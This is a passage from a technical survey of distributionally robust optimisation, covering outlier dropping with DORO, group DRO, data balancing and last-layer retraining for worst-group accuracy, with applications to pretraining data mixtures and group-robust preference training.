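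The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under an ERM model, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 examples. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, DRO became much worse and unstable again, while ERM changed only slightly. The removal result is weak evidence on its own, because removing high-loss examples also discards valid but hard ones and leaves an easier dataset. The label-flipping result is better evidence, although 20% is a lot of noise.

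### DORO: drop the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, assumes that the training data come from a mixture

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\epsilon)P_0 + \epsilon\tilde P,$$

where $\tilde P$ can be any distribution of outliers. This is Huber's contamination model from robust statistics. (In this section, $\epsilon$ is a fraction of corrupted or dropped examples.) DORO removes a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data in whatever way makes the worst-case risk of the rest lowest, which means removing the highest losses. On each batch of $m$ examples, the algorithm does the following:

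1. Compute the losses and sort them.
2. Drop the highest $\epsilon m$ losses, rounded down to a whole number.
3. Find the worst-case weights for the remaining examples.
4. Update the model with the weighted gradient.

An example that DORO drops in one batch can return later, once the model fits it better. DORO rounds down the number of examples to drop from each batch, so with batches of 128 and $\epsilon = 0.005$ it never drops any.

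The table applies DORO to the two-group problem with CVaR at level 0.2, for both explanations of the points at 1.

| Fraction dropped | Estimate | Minority loss, if the points at 1 are valid | Loss on true values, if they are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain CVaR) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| ERM, for comparison | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

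Dropping 10% of the training points is ideal if those points are errors. If they are a real minority group, dropping them leaves the group worse off than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does, because the filter removes the whole group before the adversary can give it any weight.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the DORO solution comes close to the lowest worst-case risk on the clean distribution, provided $\epsilon$ is at least the true share of outliers. The bound depends on how heavy the tail of the clean losses is. If the model's loss has a finite fourth moment, with $\sigma = (\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell^4])^{1/4}$, their proof gives an excess CVaR of at most

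$$\frac{4\sigma}{3\alpha}\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\Big)^{3/4}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about $0.42\sigma$. The corresponding bound for χ² shrinks only as $\epsilon^{1/4}$. Cutting the contamination by a factor of 16 therefore divides the CVaR bound by about eight but the χ² bound by two.

They also use a choice between two models to show that no method can improve on these rates. Suppose one model has a loss of 10 on 1% of the data and 0 on the rest, and the other has a loss of 0.5 everywhere. If the 1% is valid, the first model's CVaR at level 0.1 is 1, so the second is better by 0.5. If the 1% is corrupt, the first model's CVaR on clean data is 0, so it is better by 0.5. The training data are identical in both cases, so choosing correctly requires information from outside the dataset, and more data of the same kind would not help.

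Another theorem bounds the worst group's loss directly, but the bound can be very weak. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is never below 3.0 times the root mean square loss. Even without the theorem, a group with 10% of the population can't have an average loss above 3.2 times the root mean square loss.

### What DORO gained, and how to choose the fraction

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS and two larger datasets, CelebA and CivilComments. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task was to detect blond hair. CivilComments has 269,038 online comments, and the task was to detect toxic ones. These two datasets had 16 overlapping groups each. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

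| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| χ² ball | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| χ² ball with DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy in every comparison with plain DRO. The clearest gain was for CVaR on CelebA, where DORO also recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost. The gains on CivilComments are less certain because the confidence intervals extend two to four points on each side. On COMPAS, DORO mainly brought DRO back to ERM's level. DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 points to 4.0, though ERM's was only 0.7.

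The best fraction $\epsilon$ to drop was 20% on COMPAS but 0.5% on CelebA, so there is no useful default. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as $\epsilon$ increased. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that the best value is close to the real share of noise. That is plausible, but the peak could also reflect the size of the smallest group. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so a filter that drops 1% could in principle remove all of them.

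A more direct way to set $\epsilon$ is to check a random sample of labels by hand. Finding 5 mistakes among 1,000 examples would put the error rate between roughly 0.2% and 1.2%, with 95% confidence. That interval is wide, but it would rule out 20%. It also seems wise to look at the examples DORO drops most often, since a recognisable group among them means the filter is removing the people it was meant to help.

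### Optimism before the decision, pessimism after it

Dropping the highest losses is itself a kind of distributional optimisation, with the worst case replaced by the best:

$$\min_\theta\;\inf_{Q\in\mathcal B}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;X)].$$

If $\mathcal B$ contains all weights with $q_i \le 1/((1-\epsilon)n)$, the best-case loss is the average after dropping the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses. With squared error, minimising it is least trimmed squares, a classical robust regression method. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimistic problems of this kind recover many of the estimators in robust statistics.

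DORO combines the two by taking the best case over possible clean versions of the data, then the worst case over shifts from the chosen version. This order matches the distinction Blanchet and colleagues draw between corruption before the decision and shift after it. But the best-case step makes DORO harder to optimise. A minimum of convex functions is generally not convex, so DORO can have several local minima even when plain DRO has only one.

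Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, criticise DORO because its training algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the minimiser that its theorems describe. They also object that its theory doesn't reduce to the classical guarantees of robust statistics when the radius is zero.

They are more critical of methods that enlarge the ambiguity set to allow for outliers. One earlier proposal uses a Wasserstein distance that ignores a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability. A ball in this distance around the corrupted data contains the clean distribution, but the opponent chooses which fraction to ignore. As the radius goes to zero, the opponent drops the lowest losses, which leaves a form of CVaR. In the two-group problem with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the estimate moves from 0.1 to 0.11, further from the clean answer of 0. A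 set can therefore contain the clean distribution and still lead to a worse decision than ERM.

Li and colleagues instead treat corrupted training data and later distribution shift as separate problems. An adversary may inspect the training sample and replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of it with anything. The future distribution lies in a Wasserstein ball of order 1 around the clean distribution, and only the inputs can shift. For linear models with a convex loss of bounded slope, such as logistic regression, guarding against the worst distribution in the ball only adds a norm penalty to the average loss. The learner must then minimise this penalised average over clean data using the corrupted sample.

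Li and colleagues do this by replacing the average gradient used in ordinary training with a robust estimate of it. In a linear model, each example's gradient is its input multiplied by the slope of its loss. The estimate relies on the fact that removing a small fraction of a clean sample barely changes its mean. The resulting worst-case risk exceeds the minimum by an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, multiplied by the size of the best parameters, the spread of the inputs and the steepest slope of the loss. The algorithm requires on the order of $d/\epsilon$ examples for $d$-dimensional inputs, up to logarithmic factors.

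Unlike DORO's, this guarantee covers both the model and a practical algorithm for finding it. Its assumptions are narrower, though. The clean inputs must have bounded covariance, and the theory doesn't cover neural networks. A Wasserstein ball also offers no particular protection to small groups.

Other work keeps the subpopulation setting. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, a 2024 paper on a Bayesian form of DRO, adds a DORO-style filter to its objective. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) studies models that predict the time until an event. It assumes that the training data has Huber's contamination and that the future population mixes the same unlabelled subpopulations in different proportions.

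*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) addresses a different situation, in which outliers occur in the data the model is used on. The model then needs to be prepared for them, so dropping them from training would be a mistake. But if the loss has no upper limit, even a tiny share of arbitrary outliers makes the worst-case loss infinite. The paper aims to make such problems well-defined and practical to solve.

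### Why the worst case can rank classifiers like the average

Now suppose every label is correct. Classification error is a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so a classifier with error rate $p$ has a mean loss of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Substituting these into the variance expansion gives the worst case over a χ² ball:

$$p + \sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}.$$

The expansion is exact as long as no correct prediction needs a negative weight, which holds for $p \le 1/(1+2\rho)$. When $p = 1/(1+2\rho)$, the formula equals 1 because the opponent can put all the weight on the errors, and the worst case stays at 1 for every higher $p$. Over the range $p \le 1/(1+2\rho)$, the formula is strictly concave in $p$ and largest at the upper end, so it increases throughout.

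A classifier with a lower error rate than another therefore also has a lower worst-case error, unless both classifiers' worst-case errors are 1. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for f-divergence balls in general. Whenever the lowest worst-case error is below 1, DRO and ERM have the same best classifiers. If it equals 1, every classifier has a worst-case error of 1, so DRO has no basis for choosing among them.

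Because of this result, DRO can fail to protect small groups. Suppose one classifier is wrong on an entire minority that makes up 5% of the data and right on everyone else, while another is wrong on 6% of every group. With a χ² radius of 0.5, their worst-case errors are 27% and 30%, so DRO selects the classifier that fails the whole minority. The opponent can put extra weight on the second classifier's scattered errors just as easily as on the minority, and the second classifier makes slightly more errors overall.

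The same problem affects tuning. Choosing a model by its accuracy on the worst fraction of a validation set is almost the same as choosing by average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues selected their models using group labels in the validation data. When they selected by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of CVaR with DORO on CelebA fell from 72% to 45%, about the same as ERM's 46%. Selecting by the CVaR of the validation loss gave 40%. They conclude from Hu and colleagues' theorem that no selection rule without group information can be provably better than average accuracy, because any such rule does no better on some groups.

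### Training on log loss

Classification error has zero gradient almost everywhere, so neural networks usually train on a surrogate such as log loss, which also depends on how confident the model is. DRO on log loss does change the model, but it may change only the confidence.

If a group of inputs look identical to the model, and 80% have one label and 20% the other, ERM predicts a probability of 20% for the rarer label. With a χ² radius of 0.125, the opponent can raise that label's share to 40%, so DRO predicts 40%.

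| | ERM | DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of the rarer label | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average log loss | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Log loss on examples with the rarer label | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Worst-case log loss | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on examples with the rarer label | 0% | 0% |

The loss on the rarer label falls by 43%, but both models still predict the more common label every time. A larger radius would raise the predicted probability of the rarer label to at most 50%.

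Hu and colleagues prove a general version for common surrogate losses, including log loss. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known, some DRO solution makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest possible error on that distribution. These are strong assumptions. A restricted model can't fit each input separately, so extra weight on some examples can move its decision boundary and change its predictions elsewhere.

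For restricted models, they show that any point where DRO training can settle is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, at least for models with a single numerical output. This is because the opponent's weight increases with the loss. For χ², the weight is proportional to $(\ell-\tau)_+$, and multiplying the gradient of $\ell$ by this gives the gradient of $\frac12(\ell-\tau)_+^2$. Once training has settled, with $\tau$ fixed at its final value, DRO amounts to minimising the average squared excess of the loss over $\tau$.

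A steeper loss can help in regression, where large errors may matter disproportionately. In classification, minimising it still favours low error on the training distribution under mild conditions, but the result is more sensitive to outliers, so Hu and colleagues argue that it does more harm than good. That seems too strong in general, because the theorem doesn't determine which classifier a restricted model will learn, and the steeper loss may happen to lead to one that treats a minority better.

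This fits Levy and colleagues' digit experiment, where DRO improved the worst group's log loss much more than its accuracy, although accuracy on the worst classes also rose in their ImageNet experiment. If a user needs reliable probabilities, for example to decide when to refer a case to a person, the improvement in log loss may be worthwhile on its own. Otherwise, one should measure accuracy on the groups of interest before claiming that DRO has helped them.

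### Tying the weights together

The equivalence depends on the opponent's freedom to weight each example separately. Hu and colleagues remove that freedom by dividing the data into categories and letting only the categories' shares change. The opponent then chooses one weight per category, and the worst-case error for a moderate χ² radius is

$$p + \sqrt{2\rho\sum_z \pi_z (p_z-p)^2},$$

where category $z$ has share $\pi_z$ and error rate $p_z$. The penalty now depends on differences between categories. If the minority is a category in the earlier comparison, the classifier that fails it still has a worst-case error of 27%. The classifier with evenly spread errors has no penalty at all, so its worst case is 6% and DRO picks it. A wrong label also gains weight only along with the rest of its category, which limits the influence of isolated mistakes.

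The user must supply the categories, which might be classes, finer types within a class, or the times and places where the data were collected. Group DRO, covered in the next section, also uses labelled groups. Hu and colleagues tested the idea with linear models on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5 and the classes as categories. The table shows error rates in per cent for four of the datasets. The last three columns give the worst-case error when the class proportions can change.

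| Dataset | ERM, average | DRO, average | Structured DRO, average | ERM, worst case | DRO, worst case | Structured DRO, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

Ordinary DRO had a higher average error than ERM on all eight datasets. By the equivalence result, its worst-case classification error over the unrestricted ball was no lower than ERM's on any of them, even though it had the lowest worst-case log loss.

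Structured DRO raised average error on Adult by 3.4 points and lowered worst-case error by 11.3. On Satimage it raised average error by 7 points without improving the worst case. The test favoured the structured method, because the shifts used to score it had the same categories, divergence and radius as those used in training. If the real shift follows different categories, the same weights could leave a group with error as high as before.

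## Neural networks and known groups

In the last section, reweighting whole categories changed the linear classifier that DRO produced, because no linear classifier could fit all the data. A large neural network can often fit every training example. All its training losses then approach zero, so reweighting the examples has almost no effect on the total loss.

### When every training loss reaches zero

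If the highest loss on any training example is 0.001, every weighted average of the losses is at most 0.001, and so is the worst-case risk over reweightings, regardless of the radius. As the losses approach zero, ERM and DRO both approach their minimum, and neither objective distinguishes between models that fit the data.

A low enough average training loss ensures a low loss in every group. If losses are non-negative, a group with a share $\beta$ of the training examples can't have an average loss above the overall average divided by $\beta$. The smallest group in the Waterbirds photographs, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training examples, so an overall training loss of 0.0001 limits that group's average loss to about 0.009.

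Models that fit the training data equally well can still differ on new data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Waterbirds by ERM until it classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst group. The training objective can't reflect this failure because the network makes no errors on the training images.

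### Why the weights stop mattering

In linear regression with more parameters than examples, many models can reach the minimum loss, but training reaches the same one however the examples are weighted. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change how much of each input a step adds, but if the inputs are linearly independent, only one total combination fits all the examples exactly.

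For example, suppose the inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ have targets 1 and 0. The only exact fit that training can reach from zero is $\theta = (2/3, -1/3, 1/3)$. Giving the second example 99% of the weight changes the path to this solution but not the solution itself. In the two-group problem, by contrast, one number was used for both groups and could fit neither exactly, so the weights determined the answer.

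Classification is a little different, because logistic loss reaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. Call an example's score for its correct label its margin $m$. When $m$ is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $q$ changes it to

$$q\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log q)}.$$

Multiplying an example's weight by 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering its margin by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. This reduction matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 1,000. If a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Xu, Ye and Ruan proved in 2021 that fixed positive weights don't change this limit.

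Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended these results to weights that change during training, as they do in DRO. For linear regression, their result requires only linearly independent inputs and a training loss that goes to zero. To guarantee that the loss goes to zero, they also assume a small step size and that every example's weight converges to a positive constant. CVaR can violate the last condition because it gives some examples zero weight.

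They illustrated the regression result with six handwritten digits (five zeros and a one) and a linear model with 784 parameters. The model converged to the same parameters under ERM, equal group weights and group DRO.

For very wide, fully connected networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the reweighted and ERM models' predictions become equal as the width grows. A penalty on the size of the parameters helps only if it is strong enough to prevent a close fit. If the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the two models' predictions differ by at most $O(\sqrt\epsilon)$. For classification by wide networks, they prove a weaker result that covers only training with a penalty and inputs that are not too close to the decision boundary.

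These results apply to very long training. For a linear classifier, the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, so raising the margins by another 4.6 takes about 100 times as many steps. A real run can end long before the weights stop affecting the classifier. The wide networks in the theorems also stay close to their starting point, which ordinary networks may not. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but point to benchmarks on which DRO methods did not clearly beat ERM even with early stopping.

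The argument also suggests changing the loss. Under logistic loss, the effect of a weight fades as margins grow because the weight only shifts the margin by a constant. If the loss instead falls like $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the margin, multiplying a weight by 100 is the same as dividing the margin by 10, and that effect doesn't fade. Zhai and colleagues cite work that uses such losses to make the final linear classifier depend on the weights.

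### Group DRO

If each training example has a group label, one can use a much smaller ambiguity set than a divergence ball. Let $P_1,\dots,P_K$ be the distributions of the $K$ groups. Group DRO allows every mixture of them and nothing else:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\sum_{k=1}^K g_k L_k(\theta),$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss in group $k$ and the group weights $g_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The expression is linear in the weights, so the opponent can always do best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The problem is therefore to minimise the worst group's average loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses this objective for clinical data, with groups defined by which combination of tests a patient had.

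Group DRO's set includes the distribution that puts all the weight on the smallest Waterbirds group, even though the opponent has only three free numbers to choose with four groups. A χ² ball would need a radius of about 42 to include the same distribution, and it would also include a vast number of other reweightings of the 4,795 examples.

Group DRO has no radius to limit the opponent, which can be a problem when one group is harder to predict for reasons that no model can fix. Suppose the majority in the two-group problem has random noise with variance 1 around its value of 0. Its loss is then $\theta^2 + 1$, while the minority's is still $(1-\theta)^2$. The majority has the higher loss for every $\theta$ above 0, so group DRO returns 0. The minority, which the method is meant to protect, then has a loss of 1.00, compared with 0.81 under ERM.

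To train the model, Sagawa and colleagues update the group weights and the parameters together. In the form that Zhai and colleagues give, each step works as follows:

1. Compute the average loss $L_k$ of each group.
2. Multiply each group weight $g_k$ by $e^{\nu L_k}$, where $\nu$ is a step size.
3. Divide the group weights by their sum.
4. Give every example in group $k$ the weight $q_i = g_k/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the size of the group, and move $\theta$ against the weighted gradient.

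If the algorithm starts from the ERM estimate of 0.1 in the original two-group problem, with equal group weights and both step sizes at 0.1, the losses are 0.01 for the majority and 0.81 for the minority. Step 2 multiplies the weights by 1.001 and 1.084, and step 3 turns them into 0.48 and 0.52. The groups' gradients are 0.2 and −1.8, so the weighted gradient is $0.48\times0.2 - 0.52\times1.8 = -0.84$, and the estimate moves from 0.1 to 0.184. The minority's weight keeps rising as long as its loss is higher, and the weights stop changing only when the losses are equal, at an estimate of 0.5.

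An earlier version by Oren and colleagues switched to the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. With gradual updates and a convex loss, averaging the parameters over $T$ steps gives a worst-group loss within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the minimum. Each epoch takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training. The group weights carry over from one batch to the next, so the method also avoids computing a new worst case from each small batch, which biases mini-batch training for divergence balls.

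### What regularisation changed

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute predicts the label for most examples. In Waterbirds, the attribute is the background. In CelebA, the blond-hair task from the last section, the attribute is gender, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is the presence of words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

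| Dataset and training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
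| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard training, ERM and group DRO had almost the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI, as the theory predicts. Waterbirds was an exception, with a gap of 17 points that the paper's text does not mention. The strong penalties on squared parameter size were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual value and prevented the model from fitting the training data perfectly. With ERM, the resulting errors fell on the small groups, and worst-group training accuracy on CelebA was 40.4%, compared with 93.4% with group DRO.

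Comparing the two columns at the same penalty overstates the benefit, because a strong penalty makes ERM worse on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning each method separately, and added a simple alternative that samples every group equally often. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
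|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO's gains are still large, but on the two image datasets most of them come from equal sampling. Among 10,000 photographs with the same group proportions as CelebA's training set, group DRO makes about 35 fewer mistakes on blond men than ERM but about 200 more mistakes overall.

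For convex losses, some fixed weighting always gives the same solution as group DRO, although finding that weighting requires solving the problem first. For non-convex losses, there may be no such weighting. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

Models also generalise less well on small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives a stability bound for group DRO that depends on the size of the smallest group rather than the whole dataset. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to each group's loss before comparing the losses. At $C = 2$, the value that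 worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land but only about 0.03 for the largest group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Throwing data away

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether group DRO was needed. They compared it with sampling groups equally and with an even simpler method, which discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548, or about 3% of the training images, on CelebA.

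They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is the dataset of online comments from the last section.

| Method | Group labels for training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean if chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
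| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Equal sampling of classes | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Equal sampling of groups | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Discarding to equal groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

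The ERM row is 32 points higher on CelebA and 22 points higher on Waterbirds than the ERM results in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison. Differences in tuning probably explain most of this gap, so a good part of group DRO's original advantage came from comparing it with a weaker baseline.

The three methods that use group labels show a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI, where group DRO leads by 8.4 points. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for this dataset, because negation words appear in only a small part of it and the model still has to learn a lot from the rest.

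Discarding data relies less on regularisation and early stopping than reweighting does, because reweighting separable data doesn't move the maximum-margin boundary, but removing the examples nearest to it can. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling of groups, but by only 1.5 for discarding. Discarding also made training about seven times as fast as with group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing helps maximum-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails. A larger group contains more extreme examples, and these can push the boundary towards the smaller group.

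So discarding data is sensible to try first if the smallest group has at least a few hundred examples. Group DRO is worth the extra tuning if discarding gives clearly worse average performance than ERM, or if the shortcut affects only part of the data.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting takes less compute. It assumes that an ERM network may have learned the useful features but combined them badly, so it retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group, and keeps the rest of the network fixed. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced the method. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined it on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious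 correlations.

Both this method and group DRO have done well mainly where the small groups had hundreds of training examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested them with far fewer. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, and the smallest groups had eight images for training and two for validation. With two images, a group's validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they found it unreliable for choosing settings.

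In these tests, methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds edited versions of the training images to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Group DRO started from a network that ERM had already trained, so the comparison doesn't show how well ordinary group DRO, which is used from the start of training, would have done.

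With larger groups, group DRO remains a strong baseline. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment in which worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for DRO without groups and 56% for group DRO. A new method that also allows for uncertainty within each group reached 61%, but its results varied by about six points between runs. On CivilComments, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* reports a worst-group accuracy of 25% for a χ² ball. The paper's group-based method raised worst-group accuracy by 49 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 6 points.

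### When nobody has labelled the groups

Just Train Twice tries to find the real groups, whereas CVaR and χ² balls treat any set of high-loss examples as a group. The method trains a model briefly, collects the examples that the model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times. It assumes that a briefly trained model relies on the shortcut, so its errors are mostly the examples where the shortcut fails. The errors also include mislabelled examples.

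The last column of the table shows how much these methods depend on group labels. Without group labels in the validation data, one has to choose settings by average accuracy, and Just Train Twice then does worse than ERM. ERM with group labels only for validation reaches 73.5%, while group DRO with group labels only for training reaches 65.6%. Someone who can label only a few hundred examples should therefore use them for validation first.

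Automatic labelling is not yet a reliable substitute. Delzer and Bender tried spectral relevance analysis, which maps the image regions behind each prediction and clusters the maps. It worked poorly when the shortcut was a complex feature, such as gender, and when the small groups had very few examples. If labels exist but don't quite match the real shortcuts, group-conditional DRO is an option. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes it as adding weights for individual examples within each group, which gives a more flexible ambiguity set than group DRO.

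### When a poorly served group leaves

Without intervention, a model's high loss on a hidden group can get worse over time. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a service that retrains its model on data from its current users. Users with a high loss are more likely to leave, so the next training set contains fewer of them, and the next model performs even worse for them.

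The two-group problem shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that in each round the fraction of each group that leaves equals that group's loss, and nobody joins. Under ERM, 81% of the minority leave in the first round but only 1% of the majority, so the minority's share falls from 10% to about 2%. The ERM estimate then moves to 0.02, and after the second round the minority's share is below 0.1%. With CVaR at level 0.2, the estimate is 0.5 and both groups lose 25% of their members in each round, so the minority keeps its 10% share.

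But the robust service also shrinks much faster. After two rounds it has 56% of its original users, compared with 89% under ERM. Whether that is acceptable depends on how important it is to keep the minority, and the answer would change if poor service drove the majority away more slowly.

Hashimoto and colleagues used a χ² ball large enough to cover the minority. If the bound on the minority's loss is low enough to keep the minority's share of users above the smallest share the ball covers, the bound applies again in the next round. In a text autocomplete task, they found that DRO raised minority users' satisfaction. Levy and colleagues describe Hashimoto's algorithm as alternating between ordinary training and a search over a dual variable, with no bound on the computation required.

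### Choosing text for pretraining

Language models train on text from many domains, such as web pages, books and code, and the developers have to decide how much of each to use. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, treated the domains as groups and used group DRO to set the proportions:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model by group DRO, using the amount by which its loss on each domain exceeds the reference model's.
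3. Average the domain weights over that training run.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way on text sampled with those weights.

Subtracting the reference loss stops group DRO from concentrating on groups that are hard for every model, such as text that is inherently less predictable. In the noisy two-group problem, subtracting the unavoidable loss of 1 from the majority's loss brings the estimate back to 0.5.

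Xie and colleagues used a public collection of text with 22 domains, small models with 280 million parameters, and a final model with 8 billion. Compared with the default mixture, average accuracy on downstream tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the model reached the baseline's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Loss fell in every domain, including those with a reduced weight. Unlike most results in this section, this one shows no trade-off between the average and the worst group.

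Later comparisons have been less favourable to DoReMi. *RegMix* (Liu et al., 2024) predicted good mixtures from many small training runs, and matched or exceeded DoReMi with about a tenth of the computation. *Aioli* (Chen et al., 2024) found that none of the existing mixing methods it tested consistently beat equal sampling of the domains on average test perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. These results mostly concern average performance, so they don't show whether DoReMi protects the worst domain better than the alternatives.

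### Fine-tuning and preferences

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people disagree, training on the pooled comparisons favours the majority. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) sorts people into groups by their preferences, learns a separate reward for each group, and trains the model to maximise the lowest group's reward. The paper reports that win rates rose by more than 16% on average, and by more than 33% for minority groups, compared with training on a single reward. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh et al., 2024) applies group DRO directly to the preference loss, with groups known in advance. The worst group's loss and accuracy both improved over non-robust training.

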